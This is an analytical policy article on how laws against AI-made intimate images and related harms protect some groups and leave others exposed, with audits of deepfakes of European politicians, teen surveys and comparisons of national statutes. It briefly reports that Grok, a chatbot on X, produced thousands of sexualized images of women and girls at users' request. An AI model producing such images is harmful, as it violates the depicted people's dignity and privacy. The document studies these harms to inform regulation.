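# Who AI harm regulation protects and who it leaves exposed

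## The rules and the steps between a harm and a remedy

AI harm regulation is the body of law that aims to prevent injuries from artificial intelligence or to remedy them. It has grown piecemeal, through new statutes about AI and the extension of older privacy and negligence law to new facts. Depending on the law, an injured person may get an image removed, receive money, see someone convicted, or get nothing herself.

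Most of the rules fall into three groups. Synthetic media rules restrict making or spreading images, audio and video that AI has fabricated or altered. Under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), for instance, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. Liability rules decide who must compensate an injured person. In North Carolina, for example, someone who appears in a realistic AI-made private image can sue for damages and for an order to destroy the image, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). Incident reporting rules require companies to tell a public authority about dangerous failures. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to a state emergency office, according to a California Assembly analysis.

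### Intimate images as the main case

Sexual images are a good test of how such rules work in practice, partly because legislatures have written so many laws about them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews 63 state laws in the United States as well as the federal one.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, that are made or shared without that person's consent. Synthetic NCII is made or altered with AI. Newspapers often call it "deepfake pornography", which activists reject because "pornography" wrongly suggests consent. Ding and colleagues also count sextortion (demanding money by threatening to make or publish an image) as NCII, while other researchers count only the making of images. Two totals for NCII may therefore not cover the same acts.

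A nudify tool is an app, a site or a feature of a larger AI model that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual one. A user with no technical skill can upload a yearbook picture and have a result within minutes. Some tools do only this, and *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 of them in Apple's and Google's app stores. General-purpose products can also produce such images. According to Ding and colleagues, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot available on the site, to produce thousands of sexualized images of women and girls in December 2025.

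### Four steps

An injury becomes a case only after several steps. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described three of them in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a classic 1980–81 article in the sociology of law. The steps are naming (a person perceives that something has injured her), blaming (she holds someone responsible) and claiming (she demands something of them). They thought each step was subjective, unstable and often incomplete. The litigation scholar Herbert Kritzer later built on this by describing lawsuits as a series of stages with barriers between them.

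A person harmed by AI faces four barriers to a remedy. The first is that the rule's definition has to cover the harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans nudify tools, but the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A fabricated picture of a colleague in a bikini falls outside the ban, even though it may humiliate her.

Then someone has to find the image and report it. Usually that is the woman it depicts, who may not know it exists. It can circulate in a group chat for months without her knowledge. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament (MEPs), gives this dependence on victims as one of three reasons why EU rules have failed the women concerned. The other two are that the rules apply only after the harm has occurred and that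 the strictest duties bind only the largest platforms.

That last objection concerns the next step, where the responsible party must be someone the rule binds and an authority can find. The 200 sites in the brief are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU. European data protection law requires foreign operators to appoint a representative in the Union, but authorities can rarely enforce that duty, and many operators are anonymous. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks. The small sites need only respond to notices.

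Finally, a platform, regulator or court has to act, and much depends on who can require it to. A North Carolina policy directs state agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but it disclaims any enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues call this an agency duty rather than a right that the affected person can invoke. Action can also be incomplete. Authorities seized CFAKE, a site that hosted sexual deepfakes, in June 2026, but when Shultz and colleagues searched in late September, Google still returned results from it for the names of 10 MEPs. Those 10 people have had a remedy if the rule required only the removal of the page, but not if it required the removal of every trace.

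Incident reporting fits this scheme less neatly because the company makes the report and the injured person gets nothing from it directly. Under SB 53, she may never learn of the report, because company reports go to a state office where the public might not have access to them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. For rules of this kind, the sensible measure is the share of harmed people whose injuries come to an authority's attention.

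### The protection rate

The protection rate of a group is the share of its harmed members who receive the remedy that a rule promises. It is the product of the four steps:

protection rate = covered × reported × reachable × acted on

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. "Reported" is the share of covered cases that someone reports, and "reachable" is the share of those reported cases in which the responsible party is within reach. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds even if the steps influence one another.

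Take an invented example. Two groups have 1,000 harmed people each, and one rule applies to both.

| Step | Group A: rate | Group A: people left | Group B: rate | Group B: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed people | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| The definition covers the harm | 0.9 | 900 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Someone reports it | 0.4 | 360 | 0.2 | 180 |
| The responsible party is reachable | 0.8 | 288 | 0.5 | 90 |
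| A platform, regulator or court acts | 0.5 | 144 | 0.5 | 45 |

The rule helps 144 people in group A and 45 in group B, although its text treats the groups alike and officials act on half of the cases that reach them from each group. The difference could have causes that a reader would not find in the statute. Members of group B might be less likely to find the images or less willing to approach an authority, and the people who harm them might use offshore sites more often.

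Because the steps multiply, modest differences compound. Group A does twice as well at reporting and 1.6 times as well at reach, so the combined gap is 3.2 to 1. Matching group A's reporting would raise group B's total from 45 to 90, and matching only its reach would raise it to 72. Neither change would close the gap on its own. Better enforcement for everyone would not close it either. If the authorities acted on every case that reached them, they would help 288 people in group A and 90 in group B. Both totals would double, so the ratio would stay the same and the difference would grow from 99 people to 198.

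The figure of 90 assumes that new reporters in group B would succeed at the later steps as often as existing ones, which may not be true. People who already report probably have the more promising cases, such as an image on a well-known platform under a real name, and a campaign that persuades others to report would bring in harder ones. The reach and action rates would then fall as reporting rose, and the true gain would be smaller.

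### Rules that do not wait for a victim

An upstream rule binds those who make or supply a tool, and it applies without any request from a victim. The clearest example is the EU's ban on nudify tools, in force since December 2, 2026. A company may not put on the market a system intended to make synthetic NCII, or supply one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images if it lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The ban also covers people who use a system to make such images. An authority can enforce the ban before a woman knows that someone has uploaded her photo.

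The "reported" factor drops out of the formula. With the invented numbers, group A's rate becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 percent, and group B's becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5 percent. Both rates rise, and the ratio between them halves from 3.2 to 1.6. The gap might shrink further in practice, because the result now depends on whether the law can reach the tool's supplier. If the same few sites serve the people who target both groups, shutting those sites down protects both groups equally. The new rates count people spared a harm, while the earlier ones counted people who got a remedy after one.

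An upstream rule still depends on someone detecting the violation, having reach over the violator, and acting. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) counted nine of the 10 most-visited nudify sites as accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began to apply. One day is too short to judge a law, but the exception suggests that reach matters. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the only site that seemed to have gone was governed by the law of Estonia, an EU member state.

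The ban also does little for a person whose image is already circulating. The regulation leaves national remedies for individuals unchanged, so she still has to go through the four steps to get one.

### Exposure and protection

Two groups can differ in exposure, meaning how often the harm happens to them, and in protection, meaning what happens to them afterward. These differences have separate causes. Ding and colleagues note that DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. This is a difference in exposure alone, and it would exist under any removal law. Shultz and colleagues found that 46 of 50 affected MEPs were women, but that does not show whether women who ask for removal fare better or worse than men who do.

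Pollution from AI data centers gives a case in which both kinds of inequality show. Aguilar (2026), in *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, an opinion essay, describes Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood of Memphis that already had an oil refinery and a steel mill nearby when the AI company xAI installed 35 gas turbines to power a supercomputer. That is exposure. Across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, regulators initially classed xAI's turbines as "temporary mobile engines", which exempted them from standard permits. The residents' air did not change with the label, but their protection did. (Environmental groups say that a federal rule of January 2026 requires the permits; the Mississippi regulators disagree.)

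The amount of harm left without a remedy is the size of the group times its exposure times one minus its protection rate. A count of cases or takedowns does not separate exposure from the protection rate. If a platform reports 144 removals for a group, that could mean 1,000 harmed people and a protection rate of 14.4 percent, as in group A, or 3,200 harmed people and a rate of 4.5 percent, as in group B. If the number falls the next year, fewer people may have been harmed, or more of those harmed may have given up on reporting.

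Counting the images themselves avoids the reporting problem, but the results depend on where the researcher looks. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found that people who were not celebrities made up 55.8 percent of the targets of synthetic NCII on 4chan, an anonymous message board, compared with 4.7 percent in prior studies. They interpret this as a shift in who gets targeted, and it may well be one. But the earlier work they describe looked at dedicated nudify platforms and collections of downloadable models, so the difference could also arise if people post classmates in one place and film stars in another.

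Measuring exposure properly requires a survey of a whole population, including people who never complained, while measuring protection requires following a set of harmed people through the steps from harm to remedy. Even a good survey will miss some harms. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, warned that many injuries cannot be recorded because the injured person never perceives them. This is a serious limit for surveys of synthetic NCII, since an image can harm a woman when people see it and never mention it to her.

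### Two views of fairness

On one view, the rule in the invented example is fair because it applies the same definition, procedure and deadline to everybody. Legislators control the text of a law and, up to a point, the conduct of officials, but not who chooses to report, and some victims have good reasons to keep silent. On another view, fairness depends on outcomes for those harmed, so 14.4 percent against 4.5 percent is unfair however the rule is written. Requiring victims to find and report the image is a design choice, and it needs to be justified if the burden predictably falls harder on one group.

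Gaikwad and colleagues borrow a related pair of terms from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen: niti, the formal rules and institutions, and nyaya, what those institutions deliver to people. Nyaya is a more demanding standard than equality of outcomes, because a government could equalize the two groups by helping only 45 people in each, which would make nobody better off.

Under both views, it is wrong for an agency to answer group A's complaints and ignore group B's. The views differ on reporting and reach, where the two groups can have very different outcomes even if no official treated anyone differently.

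## Who is harmed by synthetic intimate images

There is no list of everyone who appears in synthetic NCII, so researchers can't calculate what share of them is protected. They have mostly relied on searching known websites for politicians' names and asking teenagers what has happened to them. Each method misses people the other would find, and neither covers most adults.

### Members of parliament

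Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, published two audits of politicians in the autumn of 2026. In the October audit, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or covert photos of women in public life. They searched through Google's programming interface between September 26 and 30 and did not download any images.

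Of the 50 affected MEPs, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. This implies that Parliament had some 280 women and 440 men, so the four affected men were about one in 110. Women were therefore affected at roughly 18 times the rate of men.

An MEP could be among the 50 even if no sexual image of her existed. The researchers sorted their results into five codes, and one person could fall under several.

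| What the search turned up | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that is still online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page about the MEP that links to a nudify tool | 22 |
| A live page in the MEP's name, source photos, or a request for images in a forum | 11 |
| A search record whose content is gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search record from a site that authorities have removed | 26 |

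All eight MEPs with live images were women, so about one in 35 female MEPs had confirmed images. The gateway pages, which show a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudify tool, are harder to interpret. A visitor can make an image in a few clicks and keep it on their own computer, where a web search cannot find it. There might be no images of the 22 MEPs on these pages, or a great many.

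The 37 dead records are the weakest evidence. Some probably point to images that a site has since deleted. Shultz and colleagues acknowledge that others may never have led to an image, because sites sometimes use officials' names to attract search traffic. The first three rows of the table add up to 41, so at least nine of the 50 MEPs had only dead records. It could be as many as 28, if everyone in the first and third rows also had a gateway page.

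Leftover records of one kind or the other existed for 46 of the 50. Google returned results for 10 MEPs from sites that New York prosecutors had seized about two weeks earlier, in addition to those from CFAKE. According to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026), Agora's first audit found 47 records from one seized site in Google's index more than a month after the seizure, but the researchers could not find them through an ordinary Google search. It is less clear how much such records matter to the women, since a voter who looks up the politician may never see them. Shultz and colleagues still want search engines to drop every result from a domain once authorities seize it, because the right to erasure in EU data protection law applies to one person and one web address at a time.

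For that first audit, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites in July for 5,872 members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries and found 138 women and nine men, or one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that in 38 cases the search led directly to fabricated sexual images or videos.

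After Shultz adjusted for age, seniority, political leaning, national deepfake laws and a rough estimate of migration background, women's odds of exposure were still 33 times men's. At rates this low, that means women were about 33 times as likely to be exposed. Eight of the nine men appeared only in dead search records, so the gap for live material is probably wider.

Shultz also searched for 100 invented names to check whether such sites list every name they can find. Only seven produced hits, and all seven matched the names of real adult performers. This makes indiscriminate listing unlikely, but 7 percent is high compared with the 2.5 percent of politicians who had hits. The count of politicians therefore depends on how well the coding separated them from performers with the same name. Mistakes would tend to inflate the figure for women, since so many performers are women.

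Among the women, ministers and party leaders had much higher predicted exposure than junior members. Exposure was no lower in countries with a law against deepfakes, which Shultz attributes to poor enforcement. That may be right, but some of the laws are very new (Italy's dates from October 2025), and older images can stay on foreign sites whatever the law at home.

The pattern in the United States looks similar. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress, most of them women, appeared in sexual deepfakes. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reports 35,545 images of 26 members, an average of nearly 1,400 each. Image totals are therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. The same is true of the estimate, cited by Shultz, that Grok made three million sexualized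 images in January 2026.

### Teenagers

Researchers have no list of private individuals to search for, so they usually survey them. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), by the research office of the UN children's agency, includes a question on AI-made images in nine countries. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by an American child-safety nonprofit, covers the United States. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues surveyed Australians for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026).

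| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF Innocenti | About 9,000 internet users aged 12–17, in 2024–25 | Someone used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of them in the past year | 2% on average (0.4% in Montenegro, 4.3% in North Macedonia) |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20, in autumn 2024 | They had been victims of deepfake nudes | 6% of those aged 13–17 |
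| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 people aged 16–18, in March–April 2026 | Someone shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18, and AI was involved | About 1.7% |

(The Australian rate is a product: 6.4 percent reported the sharing of an image, and 26 percent of those said that AI was involved.)

The surveys asked different questions, so these rates do not show that American teenagers are at three times the risk of others. Thorn's question was not limited to the past year, and the Australian one counted only images that somebody had shared. The samples also contain few victims. Thorn's 6 percent is about 46 teenagers, and Montenegro's rate rests on roughly four of the 1,000 or so children UNICEF Innocenti surveyed in each country. UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking the countries, because a high figure may mean that children there recognize abuse more readily or feel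 freer to talk about it.

The survey implies that about 280,000 children in Pakistan were depicted in AI-made sexual images in a year, ten times the number who said that someone had shared a sexual image of them without permission. In Brazil the two rates were almost equal, at 3.0 and 2.8 percent. The gap in Pakistan may exist because most of the children in the AI-made images had never taken an intimate photo, or because children there find it much safer to tell an interviewer about a fake picture than about a real one.

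UNICEF Innocenti extrapolates from its rates to an estimate of 1.1 million children across the nine countries, 45 percent of them in Brazil. UNICEF's earlier statement, *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026), put the number at 1.2 million in 11 countries. Both figures come from the same research project, so they are not independent evidence and can't be added together.

The statement also compared the highest national rate, one child in 25, to one child in a typical classroom. *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary of the Australian study on MP Kate Chaney's website, makes the same comparison. But the Australian "one in 25" includes teenagers who only have a close friend with such an experience, and it covers all of childhood rather than one year. A classroom average can also mislead because, according to the summary, victimization clusters within friendship groups, so some classes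 will have several victims and many will have none.

Most evidence on schools is indirect. One young woman in Montenegro told UNICEF Innocenti's interviewers that she had opened a message during recess and found her head on someone else's body. For online sexual abuse overall, 26 percent of cases across 21 countries involved someone the child first met at school, and in nine countries other children were responsible for more than a quarter of cases. The researchers did not publish separate figures for synthetic images. These may well come from classmates more often, because classmates have photos of the child.

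All three surveys miss teenagers who do not know that an image of them exists, and each has other gaps. UNICEF Innocenti questioned only children who use the internet, but a classmate could photograph a child who is never online. Thorn recruited minors through their parents or other caregivers. In Australia, fewer than one in 20 of the people invited ended up in the sample. The researchers weighted the answers by age, sex and location, but they could not correct for a reluctance to discuss abuse. None of the three surveys included children under 12. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) included children as young as nine and found that preteens were less likely than in past years to tell anyone about an online sexual experience.

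Counts of complaints fall even further short of the real total. In Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 62 percent of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34 percent of victims had done so. In the 21 countries UNICEF Innocenti studied, fewer than 1 percent of cases of online sexual abuse reached the police, a social worker or a helpline.

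In the UK, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a service run by the charity Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which gets child abuse images taken down. Report Remove received 397 reports of apparently faked images in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Abuse has probably increased, but children have only been able to mark an image as faked since 2025, so part of the rise could come from more of them using the option.

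### Boys and men

Most people in synthetic sexual images are women and girls. An article from EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, repeats a common estimate that women appear in 99 percent of pornographic deepfake videos. It adds that many nudify apps do not work on photos of men. Shultz cites a similar estimate by the research group AI Forensics that 95 percent of attempts to sexualize photos with popular tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, targeted women.

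Newswav's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* notes that boys make almost all of the sextortion reports, while girls appear in most of the child abuse images that the IWF finds. These are different kinds of data, since reports depend on who comes forward and image counts depend on what analysts find. Many of the boys will have sent a real photo to someone who deceived them, but UNICEF Innocenti points out that an extorter can now fabricate one. Its report also describes offenders who threaten to tell others that a boy is gay, whether or not it is true, which gives the boy a reason to stay silent that a count of images would not show.

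The Australian survey seems to reverse the usual pattern. It covered two experiences before age 18: having a sexual image shared without consent, and being asked by an adult for sexual talk or images online. More girls (18.9 percent) than boys (10.6 percent) reported at least one, but 26.6 percent of the boys affected said AI was involved, compared with 9 percent of the girls. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 2.8 percent of all boys and 1.7 percent of all girls had an experience involving AI.

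The difference among victims is statistically significant, although it is based on only about 25 boys and 17 girls. Its meaning is less certain because "AI" in this survey also included altered voices and chatbots. A boy who received AI-made pictures of a girl who did not exist, and then sent his own photo in return, could truthfully answer yes even though nobody had made a synthetic image of him. The result is good evidence that AI plays a part in the abuse of boys, but weak evidence that boys appear in synthetic NCII more often than girls.

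### Groups with little or no data

Much less is known about adults who are not politicians. Cubitt and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Flynn and others in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, which linked abuse through digitally altered images to a risk of several kinds of victimization. That study predates most of today's tools, so it cannot be used to estimate the current rate. *'Virtual rape'* (Davies, 2026) cites a UN Women study of female journalists, activists and human rights defenders, in which 27 percent of respondents had received unwanted sexual advances or intimate images and more than 41 percent had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse. Receiving an unwanted image is a different harm from appearing in one, so the 27 percent does not measure synthetic NCII.

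Sex workers are hard to count, whether researchers search sites by name or run surveys. A face-swapping program puts one person's face on another person's body, which may well be that of an adult performer who did not agree to the new use. A search by name finds only the owner of the face. Searching for performers' names would not solve this, because those names appear all over such sites for the performers' own work, as the seven accidental matches in Shultz's test suggest. Surveys would have to recruit sex workers specifically, and even then many could not recognize their own bodies under someone else's face.

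Ding and Suresh state that synthetic NCII disproportionately harms LGBTQ+ people and racial minorities as well as women and girls. They cite earlier research but give no rates. The claim is plausible, but current surveys are too small to test it well. LGBTQ+ people made up 19 percent of Thorn's sample. If they were victims at the average rate, the sample would include about nine LGBTQ+ teenage victims, and chance alone could raise or lower that number by three or four. Thorn recruited extra people of color and still advises readers to treat some subgroup results only as starting points for research.

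The European data are even more limited. Shultz had to use software to infer migration background from politicians' names, which is a poor stand-in for ethnicity. He left out non-binary members because there were too few for statistical analysis, and for the same reason, Cubitt and colleagues did not report separate results for gender-diverse teenagers. Neither Agora audit measured disability or income.

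### Why public figures dominate the counts

Researchers can easily count the politicians who are targeted because parliaments publish complete lists of their members, which provide both the names to search for and the total needed to calculate the share affected. Website operators also have a reason to label images with famous names, which attract visitors. A picture of a private woman may carry no name and circulate only in a chat that Google does not index. Researchers would need a full list of schoolgirls' names and access to their classmates' phones to audit schoolgirls the way Agora audited MEPs.

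Comparing groups across these studies is risky because the studies count different things. The audit of national parliaments found a rate of 2.5 percent among members, and UNICEF Innocenti found 2 percent among children. The audit picked up anything still in the index from any year, including gateway pages and dead records, and missed everything private. If only live images are counted, the rate for politicians falls to about 0.6 percent. The survey counted what children had learned about in the previous 12 months. These figures don't show whether a politician or a schoolgirl is more likely to be a target.

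Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because its blind spots affect both groups, though not always equally. Sites have more reason to label an image with a minister's name than with a backbencher's, so labeling may explain some of the extra exposure of senior women. The gap between women and men is better supported, since it appears in both Agora audits and in the data on attempts to make images.

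A high rate among politicians can also distract from the much larger number of victims who are private individuals. The two audits together found 197 politicians who were victims, while UNICEF Innocenti estimates that there were 1.1 million child victims in nine countries. Cui and colleagues found that more than half of the targets on 4chan were not celebrities. Even if a politician's risk were many times that of a schoolgirl, nearly all the people who need a remedy would be private individuals.

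## Whose image and which harm the definitions cover

In the invented example, the definition covered 90 percent of the harmed people in both groups. Actual definitions cover people less evenly. They list body parts, acts and motives, and whether a woman is covered can depend on her religion, her job and what the image's creator did with it afterward.

### What counts as intimate

The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes its list of what counts as an intimate image from a 2022 federal law on lawsuits over such images, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. The list covers the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or nipple of a woman or a girl past puberty, sexual fluids on or from a person's body, and sexually explicit conduct. It does not include buttocks or underwear, so the federal crime does not cover a fabricated picture of a woman in lingerie unless it shows sexually explicit conduct.

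The list for England and Wales is longer. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, an image is intimate if it shows exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, which count as exposed even when covered by underwear, see-through clothing or a digital blur. The Act also covers images of someone using the toilet, sexual acts, and anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual. It excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding.

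That exclusion matters for a photo altered to show a woman in a bikini, which covers about as much as underwear but is worn on beaches. In *How the law protects victims of deepfakes* (Milmo and Gentleman, 2026), Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, says the prompt "bikini" alone "would not strictly be covered". A series of prompts that produces a clearly sexual scene can still make the image intimate, according to New Statesman (2026). The legality of a bikini image could therefore depend on whether it shows the woman standing by a pool or in a sexual pose.

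The exclusion keeps everyday pictures, such as friends at a private pool, out of the criminal courts. It suits fabricated pictures less well, because the test depends on what people generally wear in public, regardless of what the woman pictured wears. Unlike a real photo, a fabricated one can show a woman in a bikini when she has never worn one.

### Headscarves

A picture altered to remove a Muslim woman's headscarf fails the English test even more plainly, since bare hair is ordinary in public. The End Violence Against Women Coalition argues in *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* that such an image can be deeply violating and dangerous, and that a law built on a white, Western idea of intimacy leaves many women unprotected. McGlynn and Rackley (2021) had already argued in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse* that the law should cover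 images of people without their religious or cultural dress. The House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee agreed in March 2025, according to SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025).

Changing Lives' *Tackling intimate image abuse through policy and practice* quotes the committee's proposed wording. It would cover an image that shows, or appears to show, a person without such attire if she commonly wears it in public for religious or cultural reasons and a reasonable person would expect privacy in the circumstances shown.

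The privacy condition works for a real photo taken in her bedroom, but someone who forges an image chooses the setting. If he puts her bareheaded in a busy street, nobody in that scene could expect privacy, so the image might escape the definition, though it would be just as false and perhaps more damaging. A better rule for synthetic images might depend only on whether somebody removed the attire without her consent. That would also answer a common worry about such laws, that people could commit a crime without knowing how a stranger dresses, because anyone who erases a headscarf from a photo has seen that she wears one.

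The government fully or partly rejected 14 of the Women and Equalities Committee's 19 recommendations, according to SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse*. The committee told the responsible minister in a letter, *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), that the response left "genuine need unmet" in several areas. The statutory definition still did not mention religious dress in August 2026.

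Ministers have since reopened the wider question with an eight-week call for evidence on abusive images of women and girls, which began on December 2, 2026. It covers real, altered, synthetic and avatar-based images, whether or not they are intimate, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026). The ministry's examples include an ordinary photo reposted with sexualized comments, a picture altered with AI and shared alongside insults, and footage from smart glasses. The ministry is asking how common these practices are, what part technology plays in them, and whether women and girls need more protection. Both the bikini and the headscarf cases would fit this description, but the ministry has not yet proposed an offence. Because the call concerns only women and girls, it may yield little about the boys who are blackmailed with fabricated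 pictures.

### Whose face and whose body

A victim must usually be recognizable as well as exposed. The 2022 American law accepts identification from information displayed with the picture, such as a name in a caption. The TAKE IT DOWN Act omits that wording and requires a face, a likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark. A photo of a body with the head cropped out and a classmate's name underneath might support a lawsuit but not a prosecution, unless a court decides that a name is a distinguishing characteristic.

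This requirement is a much bigger obstacle for an adult performer when a forgery puts another woman's face on her body. The other woman can meet the American test, but the performer qualifies only if viewers could recognize her by something else, such as a tattoo. Even then, the federal crime excludes anything an adult voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, which describes most of her work. The 2022 law also bars most lawsuits over commercial pornography. Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*, a notice from an adult-industry association, emphasizes that under the TAKE IT DOWN Act consent to make an image is not consent to publish it. That helps a performer whose private recording leaks, but does little for one who agreed to publish a film and never agreed to its use in a forgery.

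In England and Wales she has a somewhat better argument. The offence of sharing covers a film that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, and the altered film still shows her body. But images she had already agreed to make public are exempt. The outcome would depend on whether a court treated the altered film as the old film or a new one, and the wording of the Act supports either answer. Scottish law is less favorable. Revenge Porn Helpline's *Are my images intimate?* says it excludes images that any part of the public could already see, including material behind a paywall.

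Fakes must also look real. The American crime covers only a forgery that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic image, while the English offence of making a fake requires only that it appear to be a photograph or film. A drawing fails both tests. A photorealistic picture of a politician in a scene that nobody would believe would pass only the English test, because it looks like a photograph but would not fool a reasonable person.

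It is unclear whether the Act's 48-hour removal duty applies to fakes. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal provisions use two terms, "intimate visual depiction" and "digital forgery", while the removal provisions use only the first. Courts usually presume that Congress means different things by different terms, which would exclude fakes from the removal duty. However, the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the duty covers both. This second reading seems stronger and fits the law's evident purpose.

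### Making, sharing and motive

The largest differences between countries concern what the offender did. Bailie's briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), compared laws on sexual deepfakes of adults. The table gives maximum prison terms, taken from her findings for South Korea and Australia and from the American and English statutes.

| Act (synthetic image of an adult) | United States, federal | England and Wales | South Korea | Australia, federal |
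|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image and keeping it | No offence | 6 months | 7 years | No separate offence |
| Sharing it | 2 years, with proof of harm or of intent to harm | 6 months, or 2 years if the aim was distress or sexual gratification | An offence | 6 years, or 7 if the sharer also made it |
| Related acts | Threatening to publish: 18 months | Asking for an image: 6 months; threatening to share: 2 years | Possessing, buying, saving or watching: 3 years | Some states also punish making and threats |

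(The six-month limits rise to 51 weeks if a provision of a 2003 sentencing law comes into force.)

A man who makes a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop commits no crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which amended the law of England and Wales, makes this an offence whatever his motive, unless he reasonably believed that she consented or can prove a reasonable excuse. Asking somebody else to make the picture is also an offence, even if no picture results and wherever in the world the other person is. This resolves the question the law firm Mills & Reeve raised about whether the user or Grok "creates" the image, because a user who did not create it still asked for it.

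Protection also varies within countries. Bailie notes that Florida punishes both generating and soliciting such images with up to five years in prison, while Texas punishes production with up to one year. The Australian states of Victoria and New South Wales allow up to three years for making one. Northern Ireland had no such offence in August 2026, although its justice minister planned to add one to a pending bill, and Scotland was still considering its own. A 2024 briefing on Clare McGlynn's website listed Victoria, Texas, South Korea and the Netherlands as having criminalized creation.

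A law also protects nobody before it takes effect. The UK Parliament passed the creation offence in 2025, but it took effect only on February 6, 2026, after Grok's users had produced their images of women in bikinis and underwear. While that was happening, McGlynn told Big Issue that the government had refused to give a starting date. The new offence cannot help victims of images that someone made in those weeks but never shared.

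The time limit creates another gap. Prosecutors must start a case within three years of the act, and within six months of having enough evidence. A woman who finds a four-year-old picture on her former partner's computer is too late, although she could not have complained earlier. The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* shows that ministers extended the limit for the basic sharing offence to the same three years. That limit helps victims of sharing more, because shared images tend to be discovered sooner.

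Sharing an image is a crime under the American Act only if it counts as "publishing", which the Act does not define. The Congressional Research Service warns that a court might not count an email or direct message to one person as publishing, though at least one federal court, dealing with a different law, treated Twitter's direct messages that way. A court could decide either way on a school group chat with 30 members. Under English law, giving or showing the image to a single person is enough for the crime.

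American prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to harm an adult victim or that the image did harm her. Psychological harm counts, so many victims could meet this test. But a victim may have to describe her distress in court, and someone who never learned of the image can rely only on the publisher's intent. The basic English offence doesn't require proof of intent to harm or actual harm. The more serious version requires a motive, but sexual gratification qualifies, so it covers a man who posts fakes for other men to enjoy and doesn't care whether the woman finds out.

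### Images of minors

For people under 18, Congress dropped several of the obstacles. Prosecutors don't have to show that the child withheld consent or suffered harm, and the exclusions for public exposure and matters of public concern do not apply. The maximum sentence is three years instead of two. But the publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Harm without such intent can therefore satisfy the law when the victim is an adult but not when the victim is a child. This gap is probably small in practice, since most people who post a fake nude of a classmate have one of those aims.

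Separate, harsher federal laws already covered child sexual abuse material. Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* describes the Act's new crime as covering intimate images of minors that do not meet the legal definition of such material.

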